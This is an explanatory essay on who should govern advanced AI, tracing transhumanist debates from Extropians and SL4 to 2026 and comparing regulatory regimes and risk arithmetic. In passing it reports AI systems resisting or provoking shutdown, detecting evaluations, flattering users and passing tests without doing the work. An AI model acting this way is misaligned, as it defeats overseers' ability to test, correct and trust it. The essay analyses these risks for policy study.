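# Should governments or developers be responsible for managing advanced AI?

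## What does responsibility for advanced AI mean, and who is arguing about it?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that performs at or beyond human level across most intellectual work. The term also covers the systems that developers are now building towards that level. A developer is any company, laboratory or research group that trains such systems, though private companies do nearly all of this work. Legislatures are now considering whether developers or governments should decide how far it goes, but a small circle of writers took up the question long before any such system existed. Most of them were transhumanists, people who think humanity should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. They have argued about it since about 2000, at first on email lists that few outsiders read.

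"Responsibility" covers three jobs: deciding whether a system may be built and later released to the public, checking that it is safe, and answering for any harm it causes if it is unsafe, by paying compensation or facing punishment. Someone who wants to "leave it to the developers" may mean only the first job. They could consistently believe that companies should make the decisions and that courts should make them pay heavily for bad ones.

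### One training run under four regimes

Developers make a model through a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Imagine that a company tests a newly trained model and finds that it gives better advice on growing a dangerous virus than the previous model did, and the company cannot rule out that it would help a novice. The model also seems to notice when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several real companies faced the first problem in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards, and that the second has become more common. The imaginary company releases its model too. Six months later a criminal gang uses it to break into a hospital's network, and patients suffer.

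Under developer discretion, the company's directors decide whether to start the run and whether to release the model. The company's own staff, perhaps with some invited outsiders, do the checking against a policy the company wrote. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. The state still has a part, because the hospital can sue and have a court decide whether the company was careless, but only after the event, and the hospital has to prove its case. The industry developed roughly under this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, described risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

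Compulsory disclosure leaves the decision with the directors but requires them to tell a government office about the run and hand over the test results. Officials who read about the virus and object cannot stop the release, but they can warn the public or ask the legislature for stronger powers. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies training large models to share their safety results with the government from October 2023 to January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government might build human-level AI itself, calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the most capable models. Disclosure also changes the hospital's position a little, because the filings show what the company knew and when.

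Under licensing, a regulator decides whether the company may release the model, as with a new medicine. Stricter versions also require approval before the company begins a training run above a set amount of computing power. The regulator sees the virus result and can refuse approval or attach conditions. Its own staff may do the checking, or it may approve outside auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a looser system, in which the government authorises several private bodies that compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification. Developers would join by choice, so they would keep the final say. In a true licensing system, the company would normally still pay for the hospital's losses, but it could argue in its defence that the regulator had approved the model. The legislature has to decide how much weight to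 give that defence, and giving it a lot would weaken the company's reasons to look for dangers the regulator missed.

In a state project, the government builds the model or takes direct control of the companies that do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that this would not require literal nationalisation. Officials decide whether the training run goes ahead, officials or their contractors do the checking, and the hospital has to claim against the state, which in many countries it can do only as far as the state's own statutes allow. The state is then responsible for all three jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours spreading them across a partnership of several democracies and private firms, partly because changes this large may need democratic consent.

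| Regime | Who decides on building and release | Who checks safety | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discretion | The developer | The developer, with any outsiders it invites | The developer, if a court finds it at fault |
| Compulsory disclosure | The developer | The developer, while officials read the results | The developer, with its own filings as evidence |
| Licensing | A regulator | The regulator, or auditors it approves | The developer, perhaps with the licence as a partial defence |
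| State project | The government | The government | The state, as far as its own law allows |

Real arrangements mix these, and another option is for nobody to build advanced AI at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared light-touch private development, an American national project and an international halt. They rated the danger of losing control of the AI as high under both private development and the national project, and low only under the halt. In their ratings, moving from private development to the national project lowered the danger of misuse from high to low, but raised the dangers of war and of a permanent bad regime from middling to high. These are the judgements of two researchers at an institute that campaigns for such a halt, and nobody has measured the dangers involved. Still, the ratings suggest that the party that holds the responsibility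 may be unable to carry it out.

### Why some expect harm that nobody could undo

Much of the debate's intensity comes from worry about superintelligence, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this worry back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s, Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. He called this an intelligence explosion, and thought that the first machine to outdo people in this way would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

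Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not be docile. He starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue a trivial or horrible goal. Whatever the goal, staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal from being changed would help the system reach it. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose task is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into a factory and prevents its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

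An off switch is harder to design than it sounds. Burden and colleagues summarise work by Nate Soares and others on a system that acts to get the highest possible score. The system resists shutdown if being shut down scores too low, and tries to provoke its overseers into pressing the button if being shut down scores too high. Designers can try to make the system exactly indifferent to shutdown, but then it has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown unless things go extremely well.

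The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that a superintelligence would pursue some goal as relentlessly as possible. Burden and colleagues observe that humans have general intelligence without behaving this way. It is unclear whether artificial minds would have to. Evidence from existing systems does not settle the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but that they were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. Systems have become considerably more capable since then.

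The importance of each of the three jobs depends on whether the pessimists are right. If they are, making developers answer for harm is close to useless as a safeguard, since no court can compensate anybody for human extinction, and safety depends on who decides and who checks beforehand. If they are wrong, liability can provide much of the protection it provides for cars and medicines, and stopping a developer in advance means losing some of AI's benefits. Transhumanists tend to worry more than other people about those lost benefits. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a debate in which the philosopher Max More pointed out that everyone now alive is dying of ageing, which advanced AI might help to prevent.

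### The transhumanists

More has been in this argument longer than almost anyone. In 1988, as a British graduate student in California, he started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. The Extropians email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his own version, extropianism, was strongly libertarian. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, shows that More went further than ordinary libertarians and rejected all formal political organisations, including libertarian parties. His wife, the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, later became the institute's president and in 2001 announced a coalition to defend new technologies, including AI, against those who wanted to stop them.

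Transhumanists argued over whether an extropian had to be a libertarian. In an October 1997 message, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom withdrew his earlier description of extropianism as transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state altogether. More had objected that the movement's written principles never included libertarianism as a defining idea. That may be so, but *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) cites a poll from early 2002 in which 56% of the people on the list called themselves libertarian or anarchist. By then More had softened his position, replacing the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society", which allowed for the rule of law.

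Anders Sandberg, who founded a Swedish transhumanist group and later studied large-scale risks at Oxford, had noticed by 1994 that transhumanism has no fixed politics and that people attach it to the views they already hold. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, which reflected that observation by being open to every political tendency. Its founders wrote in their declaration that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through "unnecessary prohibitions" and also tragic if a technological disaster or war wiped out intelligent life, but they did not say which danger should worry legislators more.

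James Hughes, an American sociologist, argued for what he at first called democratic transhumanism. In 2004 he and Bostrom set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which became the main home of the movement's left wing, the technoprogressives. Bostrom (2005) explains in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they differed from the extropians in wanting government to play a much bigger role, both in making new technologies safe and in ensuring that everyone could have them. David Wood, a British futurist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, belongs to this wing and wants strong public oversight of AI. Surveys of the association's members that Hughes himself ran between 2003 and 2007 found about two on the left for every conservative or libertarian.

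Meanwhile, AI got its own mailing list, SL4, in February 2000. The name referred to the fourth and most extreme "shock level" in a ranking of technologies by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who thought that most people could not reason clearly about technologies too far beyond what they already knew. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written by a member of the list, describes a long argument over whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default, in which Yudkowsky insisted it would be dangerous. That recollection may combine events from several years. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, to build a reliably benevolent superintelligence, which he called a Friendly AI. The institute later gave up that ambition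 and turned to the dangers. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it employs Barnett and Scher and advocates the halt they describe.

Other writers worked outside Yudkowsky's institute or came to disagree with its approach. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputed Yudkowsky's plans in the early 2000s and wanted elected governments to regulate AI developers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later headed Humanity+, favours open development by many people. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts that machine intelligence will transform civilisation by 2045, expects people to merge with it and doubts that attempts to stop it would work. Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer and former physicist, is also enthusiastic about AI and would let its development continue.

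Several founders of AI safety came out of this milieu. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Its first organisations included Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005 and where Sandberg joined him. The Oxford institute's seed money was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, Bostrom had talked with Martin about existential risk and transhumanism. The ideas spread well beyond the movement. Bell and Taillandier link Bostrom's work to more than $300 million of investment in AI safety since 2015, and many of the researchers funded by such money have probably never thought of themselves as transhumanists.

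In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to argue about AI, nearly thirty years after some of them first argued about it by email. Yudkowsky, who had started out on a largely libertarian mailing list, now wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. The others put more weight on the risks of never building advanced AI. Vita-More told them that they were all good people and had known each other for decades, but added "We're not aligned", using the field's word for a machine that shares its makers' values.

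## Why did some transhumanists want AI left to its developers?

The call for a treaty backed by bombing reversed most of what Yudkowsky had once written about AI policy. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for building a Friendly AI, he marked each policy with a plus or a minus. He gave a minus to regulation and to relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology because it is too dangerous. He objected to regulation mainly because he thought officials would not understand what they were regulating. More, who also wants to keep AI away from a central regulator, objects that restrictions cause deaths too, and that people who want to restrict a technology should have to prove their case.

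### Trusting the ablest researchers

Yudkowsky guessed that the most advanced AI projects would have the brightest researchers, because advanced AI is hard to build, and that these researchers would be the most likely to work out how to make it Friendly. Nobody would have to enforce this. He also predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. A careful project would then lose little ground to a careless one, and would not need legal protection from faster rivals.

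Yudkowsky next considered a review board of eminent scientists. Such a board could do some good if it understood Friendly AI better than just the weakest of the leading projects, because that project would improve by obeying it. But all the other leading projects would also have to obey the board, and they would get worse. Yudkowsky asked why a committee that could not work out how to build AI would work out how to make it Friendly.

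Whether the board would reduce the danger depends on how many projects finish. Suppose, for illustration, that nine good projects each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth, run by less able people, has a 30% chance. If all ten finish, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 36%. If a clumsy board doubles the danger from each good project to 2% but cuts the danger from the bad one to 10%, the total falls to about 25%, even though the board makes nine of the ten projects more dangerous. The answer changes if only the first project to finish counts, because its superintelligence prevents any rival from appearing. If that project is one of the good ones, the board has doubled the danger. Yudkowsky expected a single winner of this kind, and his argument against the board is much weaker for anyone who doesn't.

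Yudkowsky also thought that a committee would choose the wrong rules. Every proposal he had heard to make some aspect of AI design compulsory involved an "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must obey. Such rules appeal to people who imagine the AI as a resentful human who naturally wants to dominate but can be restrained by strong enough controls. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI could rewrite itself, and it treated its programmers' statements as fallible evidence about what it should value. A legislator who wanted unbreakable controls would see both abilities as loopholes and close them. Yudkowsky also believed that no controls could restrain an AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly.

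Yudkowsky did not see how Congress could enforce the right theory even if it adopted it. He compared the problem to legally requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. Programmers who understand the idea would comply, mostly by doing what they would have done anyway, and the others would produce code that looks modular but probably isn't. Some safety rules avoid this problem. For example, the Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. An inspector can check for this encryption fairly easily, but would find it harder to check whether an AI's programmers have been honest with themselves about the values they are teaching it. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could write a law that was objectively verifiable in court and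 also guaranteed a Friendly AI.

A guarantee is a lot to ask, since no law on aircraft or medicines guarantees safety. Countries keep those laws because they reduce deaths. If one unfriendly superintelligence would kill everyone, lowering the chance of it from 30% to 20% would still be worth a great deal. But the comparison with modular code does describe one way any safety rule for AI can fail. A company can run every required test and publish every required document without anyone there understanding whether the model is safe.

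Yudkowsky also worried about politics. He expected to improve his theory, and thought that official backing for any theory, including his own, would replace argument with a contest for influence. In his view, the argument "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as somebody else makes it too. He also thought relinquishment was impossible. When the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in 2000 that "we" must give up the most dangerous technologies, Yudkowsky answered that a humanity united enough to do that could more easily end world hunger. He expected a ban to drive the work into secrecy and give the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness.

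He wanted people who understood the problem to judge each project and put informal pressure on it. Test problems and lists of design features could aid their judgement but not replace it. He combined this with what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and speeding it up. Selective support starts to work with the first donor or programmer, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it. His example was the Singularity Institute, which started a Friendly AI project, urged other projects to adopt the idea and spread Yudkowsky's paper as widely as it could.

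He thought speed mattered because the most capable researchers would lose their advantage as computers got more powerful. Building an AI would take less intelligence, until any good hacker could do it, but inventing a theory of Friendliness would take as much as before. So he wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became fast enough for AI at all. With far more computing power than that, developers could get an AI through something like directed evolution, trying huge numbers of variations and keeping what works, without understanding the result. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred.

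Modern AI development looks more like this exception than like the situation Yudkowsky was planning for. Developers use enormous amounts of computing power to adjust billions of numbers automatically until a model performs well, and then study what they have made. They do not write its abilities line by line. This is not literally evolution, and the people who do it are very able, but their skill at producing capable models has not given them the understanding of artificial minds that he was counting on. By his own reasoning, the brightest researchers are no longer much of a safeguard. He has since drawn that conclusion himself. Mindplex reports that he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because nobody can inspect the workings of today's models.

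### What regulation would have to assume

Hibbard never accepted the argument of 2001. He wrote in a later critique that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, and that rich organisations would build AIs to serve themselves. Yudkowsky replied on two mailing lists on 10 May 2003 that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is that somebody might do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that fairly represented all of humanity, while anyone who didn't know how would be committing suicide, whatever values they had in mind. He therefore saw nothing for the public and the developers to fight over.

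He listed six assumptions about AI that he believed Hibbard's proposals depended on, and rejected them all. More than twenty years later, some of them look more plausible than he expected.

| What regulation assumes, according to Yudkowsky | How far it holds for the systems of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | Partly. Most use is like this, but systems also work alone for long periods and sometimes do things that nobody asked for |
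| An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory | Roughly. Leading developers use similar methods, and more computing power usually brings more ability, though better training methods matter too |
| No AI rapidly improves itself, and there is no decisive "first" AI, because everyone's systems advance at a similar rate | So far. Several developers are close together, but they now use their models to help build the next ones, which could change this |
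| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because giving it reliable values is easy | No. Training shapes a model's behaviour but does not fix it reliably |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | No, and developers cannot do it either |
| Officials can understand some settings that matter to society, and developers' conflicts of interest over them do more harm than officials' lesser competence | The first half holds for such things as security and what a model will help with. The second half is the main point in dispute |

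Officials can't read a model's values from its design, but that was a good reason to exclude them only while people expected researchers to do better. Regulators also don't need that ability if they can test how the model behaves. For example, they use trials to approve medicines whose workings scientists only partly understand. Trials of AI are less dependable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded.

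Yudkowsky has turned out to be right that it is difficult to give an AI reliable values, but this helps the case for leaving AI to developers less than he supposed. He told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. If no researchers understand that much, neither guidelines nor trust in the researchers will make the project safe. The remaining option is not to build the system, which is the position Yudkowsky eventually reached.

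He did agree with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous. His reason was that they might let people with no real understanding of AI produce it by brute force. This is close to the reasoning behind compute thresholds (amounts of computing power above which a legal duty or ban applies), although he did not draw any such policy from it in 2003.

Most of the disagreement was about rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky feared AIs that "go FOOM", his phrase for an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to react to. He had little to say against regulating anything else. He was not worried about programs that belonged to powerful organisations and had major social effects but could not improve themselves rapidly. If officials could understand what was in dispute, he wrote, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

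Yudkowsky's early case against regulation hardly applies to the AI systems now on sale, which are the ones legislatures are arguing about. Powerful organisations own these systems, and each generation has taken months to build, with people involved throughout. His case would apply again to a system that began to improve itself faster than officials could follow, but developers might not be able to follow it either.

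### The proactionary principle

More's position has held up better because it does not depend on any particular theory of what AI will be like. He developed it in opposition to the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties had adopted by 2004. One well-known version, the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder, since it covers only serious or irreversible damage and refers to cost-effective measures.

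Vita-More chaired an Extropy Institute summit in 2004 at which participants criticised the precautionary principle and looked for an alternative. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft that came out of the summit, More put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He complained that precaution always means assuming the worst case for a new technology while assuming that going without it will cause no disaster. He argued that restrictions damage people's health by holding back living standards, and that infection and famine go on killing people while officials attend to dangers that may not exist. If earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, he wrote, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays.

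*The Proactionary Principle* (2008), More's fuller version, has ten components, many of which would suit a careful regulator. More says decision-makers should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count the benefits a restriction would sacrifice. They should use disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and listen to everyone the decision might affect. They should consider a restriction only where the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. Any restriction should be proportionate and as narrow as it can be while still working, and they should plan its review in advance.

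None of this requires developers to make the decision, since a government office could pick the experts and weigh what they say. Developers benefit from the starting point because they can carry on for as long as the evidence is unclear. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) explain in *Knowing and acting* why such a starting point is not neutral. In their example of fossil fuel production, the companies gain by acting early and do not bear the full burden of contamination, while people worried about their water are better off waiting until more is known about the possible harm. AI developers are in much the same position, since they collect the revenue from an early release while strangers share the danger.

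The principle also gives unclear guidance about superintelligence. More gave priority to known dangers over hypothetical ones, immediate threats over remote ones and more certain threats over less certain ones, all of which make preventing an AI catastrophe a lower priority. Yet he also gave priority to irreversible effects over passing ones and to measures with the highest expected value, meaning the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes, so preventing extinction ranks near the top by expected value. But More put expected value last among his criteria, and if he meant the order as a ranking, known dangers take priority over a hypothetical AI catastrophe.

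Another difficulty is that More's method depends on someone surviving to repair the damage. He wanted people to learn by acting, and to deal with side effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition. X-rays injured many of the people who first worked with them, and medicine learned from those injuries. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) accepts this approach for what he calls harm, which stays local and leaves people wiser, but not for ruin, by which he means failure on a global scale.

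### Eight conditions or four routes

Much therefore depends on how probable the disaster is. In his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, to which Wood was replying, More addressed this with a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. To destroy humanity, an AI would need to have real intelligence, the ability to act in the world and an alien morality, and to be agentic (able to act independently), uncontrollable, unique, self-improving and deceptive. If a disaster requires all eight, its probability is the product of theirs. With a 50% chance for each, that is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

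Wood thought this was the wrong calculation. He grouped the ways an AI could cause a catastrophe into four families and argued for adding their probabilities. Somebody might misconfigure or hack the AI, its design might be flawed, it might meet conditions its makers had not foreseen, or it might interact badly with other AIs. If these are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of disaster. (Plain addition gives 20% because it double-counts cases in which two routes occur together.) The percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much the answer can depend on the method. Multiplying eight even chances gives a risk that many people would ignore, far below the 18.5% from four unlikely routes.

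A proper estimate multiplies the probabilities of the conditions along each route and then combines the routes. If each of four routes required eight conditions, each with a 50% chance, the total probability would still be only 1.6%. So Wood needs to show both that there are several routes and that they are fairly easy.

A worse problem with the 0.4% figure is that the conditions tend to go together, so multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. An AI that is intelligent, agentic and deceptive is much more likely to be uncontrollable than an AI picked at random. If the first condition has a 50% chance and each of the other seven has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is 24%, about sixty times larger than 0.4%. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. Several AIs could do the damage together, and an AI could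 help someone make a virus without having an alien morality.

Wood's sum can also be wrong. If all four routes start from the same mistake, they will tend to happen together, and the total may be little more than 5%. He also wrote that catastrophe would come from adverse developments in two or more factors in combination. That does not fit very well with adding the probabilities, because the chance that independent factors go wrong together comes from multiplying them. With four independent factors at 5% each, the chance that at least two go wrong is only 1.4%.

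More replied to Wood three days later and partly conceded. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up listing his obstacles to disaster without doing so. He thought adding made a lot of sense for the full range of dangers from AI, but still considered his own approach mostly appropriate for the one scenario he had been addressing, the "AI doom" that some people were loudly predicting.

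This is a fair point against anyone who predicts doom by one particular path, since they have to defend every step of it. It is much less useful for deciding policy, because whoever is responsible for safety has to guard against every path at once. More did not claim that developers could do without precautions. He pointed out that his essay proposed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and that he wanted the law to hold AI's creators and users liable for harm. He opposed a central department of AI, which he expected to serve its own interests or those of the industry.

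### The cost of waiting

More also argues that people die while they wait for new technology, an argument that works even if the danger is large. The 2004 draft already listed the ravages of ageing among the things that new technology should relieve, and he was still pressing the point on Yudkowsky in January 2026. Bostrom (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building a superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

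His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person has 40 years left without it. If it is launched and goes well, everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, launching gives the average person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be one in three.

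Few people who favour delay want it to last for ever, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. If the danger starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the danger starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at 95%. Some of these results change sharply if people care more about the near future than the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year and no progress on safety, the best choice at a 50% risk changes from launching immediately to never launching.

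The model counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for another paper, but many readers find the omission decisive. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would do them very little harm. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the new paper as a striking evolution from the precautionary stance of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though some of the change comes from addressing a different question.

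The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own operation, but a developer that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people. Bostrom grants that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he adjusts his model for this caution, the recommended delays become somewhat longer, but he still applies one attitude to risk to everybody.

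Delaying AI causes deaths only if AI would have prevented them, and More has become less sure that it would. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts whether current designs, including large language models, will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If More is right, slowing their development would lead to fewer deaths than his argument implies. It would also prevent less harm, since systems that cannot become superintelligent are less dangerous.

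Wood is as keen as More to defeat ageing, but he would rather do it directly, through medical research. He is executive director of a foundation that tests rejuvenation treatments on middle-aged mice, and he argues that funding these experiments would reduce the danger from AI, because people who expect medicine to save them have less reason to gamble on a superintelligence. Wood has an obvious interest in the funding, but Bostrom's reasoning supports him. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for safer AI would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

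Even without such a breakthrough, Bostrom's results do not make a strong case for leaving the timing to developers. In many of the settings he tried, the best plan is to move quickly until advanced AI is ready, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully, because researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they can study the real system. He warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. But the pause would have to begin just when a company had a very valuable finished system and competitors close behind. Its directors would be under great pressure to keep the pause short, and supporters of government control doubt that they would resist.

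## Why did others want governments in charge?

Hibbard thought commercial pressure would cause harm long before anyone had to decide on a pause, because it would affect the AI's purpose. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the owners of the largest computers, not the researchers who worked for them, would set the values of the most dangerous AIs. Corporations would want their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would want theirs to pursue political and military power.

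He accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Either way, the ideas would reach organisations that could afford a $5 billion computer, while the researchers had $5,000 computers. He expected that the dangerous AIs would be the ones that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and he thought only wealthy organisations would operate them.

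Much of this has happened. In 2017 researchers at Google published the design behind today's large language models, and the leading developers now use versions of it on computers that cost many billions of dollars. But Hibbard distinguished too sharply between owners and researchers, since researchers helped found several of the leading companies, partly because they were worried about safety. They still had to raise the money from investors who expect a return, so his point about incentives applies to them too.

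Hibbard listed governments among the dangerous owners of AI, so his case for trusting one with it relied on voters. He wanted a broad public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to push elected governments into creating an agency that would monitor AI projects and enforce rules. Yudkowsky objected that trusting the good intentions and competence of governments was just as dangerous. Hibbard agreed, and said he had never claimed that safe AI was certain, only that unsafe AI was certain without such a movement. However, elections are a weak check on secret military work, and voters who fear a foreign enemy may want the kind of AI that worried him.

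### Yudkowsky's challenge

On 26 May 2003 Hibbard set out three policies: prohibit AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it. He thought prohibition was politically unlikely because people would want the wealth that AI creates, and technically impossible without stopping technological progress worldwide. He thought the public would never tolerate unregulated AI once machine intelligence began to surprise them. That left regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives. He expected it to become useful only after a real breakthrough, probably decades later, and thought regulating the experiments of 2003 would be counter-productive.

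He answered the complaint that officials could not understand an AI's design by saying that its designers would have to convince regulators it was safe, as designers of other dangerous technologies do. He added that governments could hire very able people, as the United States had for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Yudkowsky responded by asking for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome "if the government attempted to enforce it". He said nobody who had proposed AI regulation to him had ever been able to give one. The word "attempted" makes this harder because it excludes any rule that would help only if everybody obeyed.

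Hibbard answered three days later, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement. Under his rule, any machine that learned and could perform at least 10¹⁵ mathematical operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would try to increase what that program measured. Hibbard guessed that machines below the 10¹⁵ threshold could not be far more intelligent than humans. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could apply for an exemption and accept inspections.

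He described a strict and a looser way to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. Like the Manhattan Project, it would include private contractors and competing designs, and it would have enough money to draw talented designers away from illegal projects. Under the looser version, the government would also license outside projects and embed inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying.

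Hibbard planned to catch illegal projects partly through their chips. Although many people own chips, few companies have the factories to make them, so those manufacturers could build a mechanism into every powerful chip to shut it down if it was running in a large cluster whose owner had no inspection certificate. The government could also restrict the fastest chips to certified data centres. Police would recruit informers, since an AI project needs many skilled people, some of whom may quarrel with colleagues or accept bribes. Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. He admitted that some developments would undermine the plan, such as a human-level AI that needed only 10¹¹ operations a second.

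Yudkowsky criticized the value Hibbard had chosen. Hibbard's reply of 30 May quotes him as saying that an AI that wanted to see happy faces could drug everyone, or replace them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would also appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent AI would learn what human happiness consists of, just as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice and had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

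Yudkowsky was right about this. An AI could understand that a mannequin isn't happy and still prefer the mannequin, if its training had rewarded it for producing smiles. Developers have since seen milder cases. Models that learn from people's approval tend to flatter them, and models rewarded for passing a test sometimes pass it without doing the work.

However, Hibbard's chip controls, licences and inspections do not depend on the happiness rule, and a government could use them to enforce a better rule or a complete ban. Yudkowsky's complaint that Congress did not know how little it understood applies much more to writing a rule about an AI's values than to counting chips.

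### Counting operations

Hibbard limited how fast a machine could work, while modern compute thresholds usually limit the total number of operations in a training run. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a machine would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform that many operations.

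A single chip is now roughly that fast. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for training. To finish a large run in a reasonable time, they use many chips at once. If 100,000 chips work at 40% of full speed, they perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

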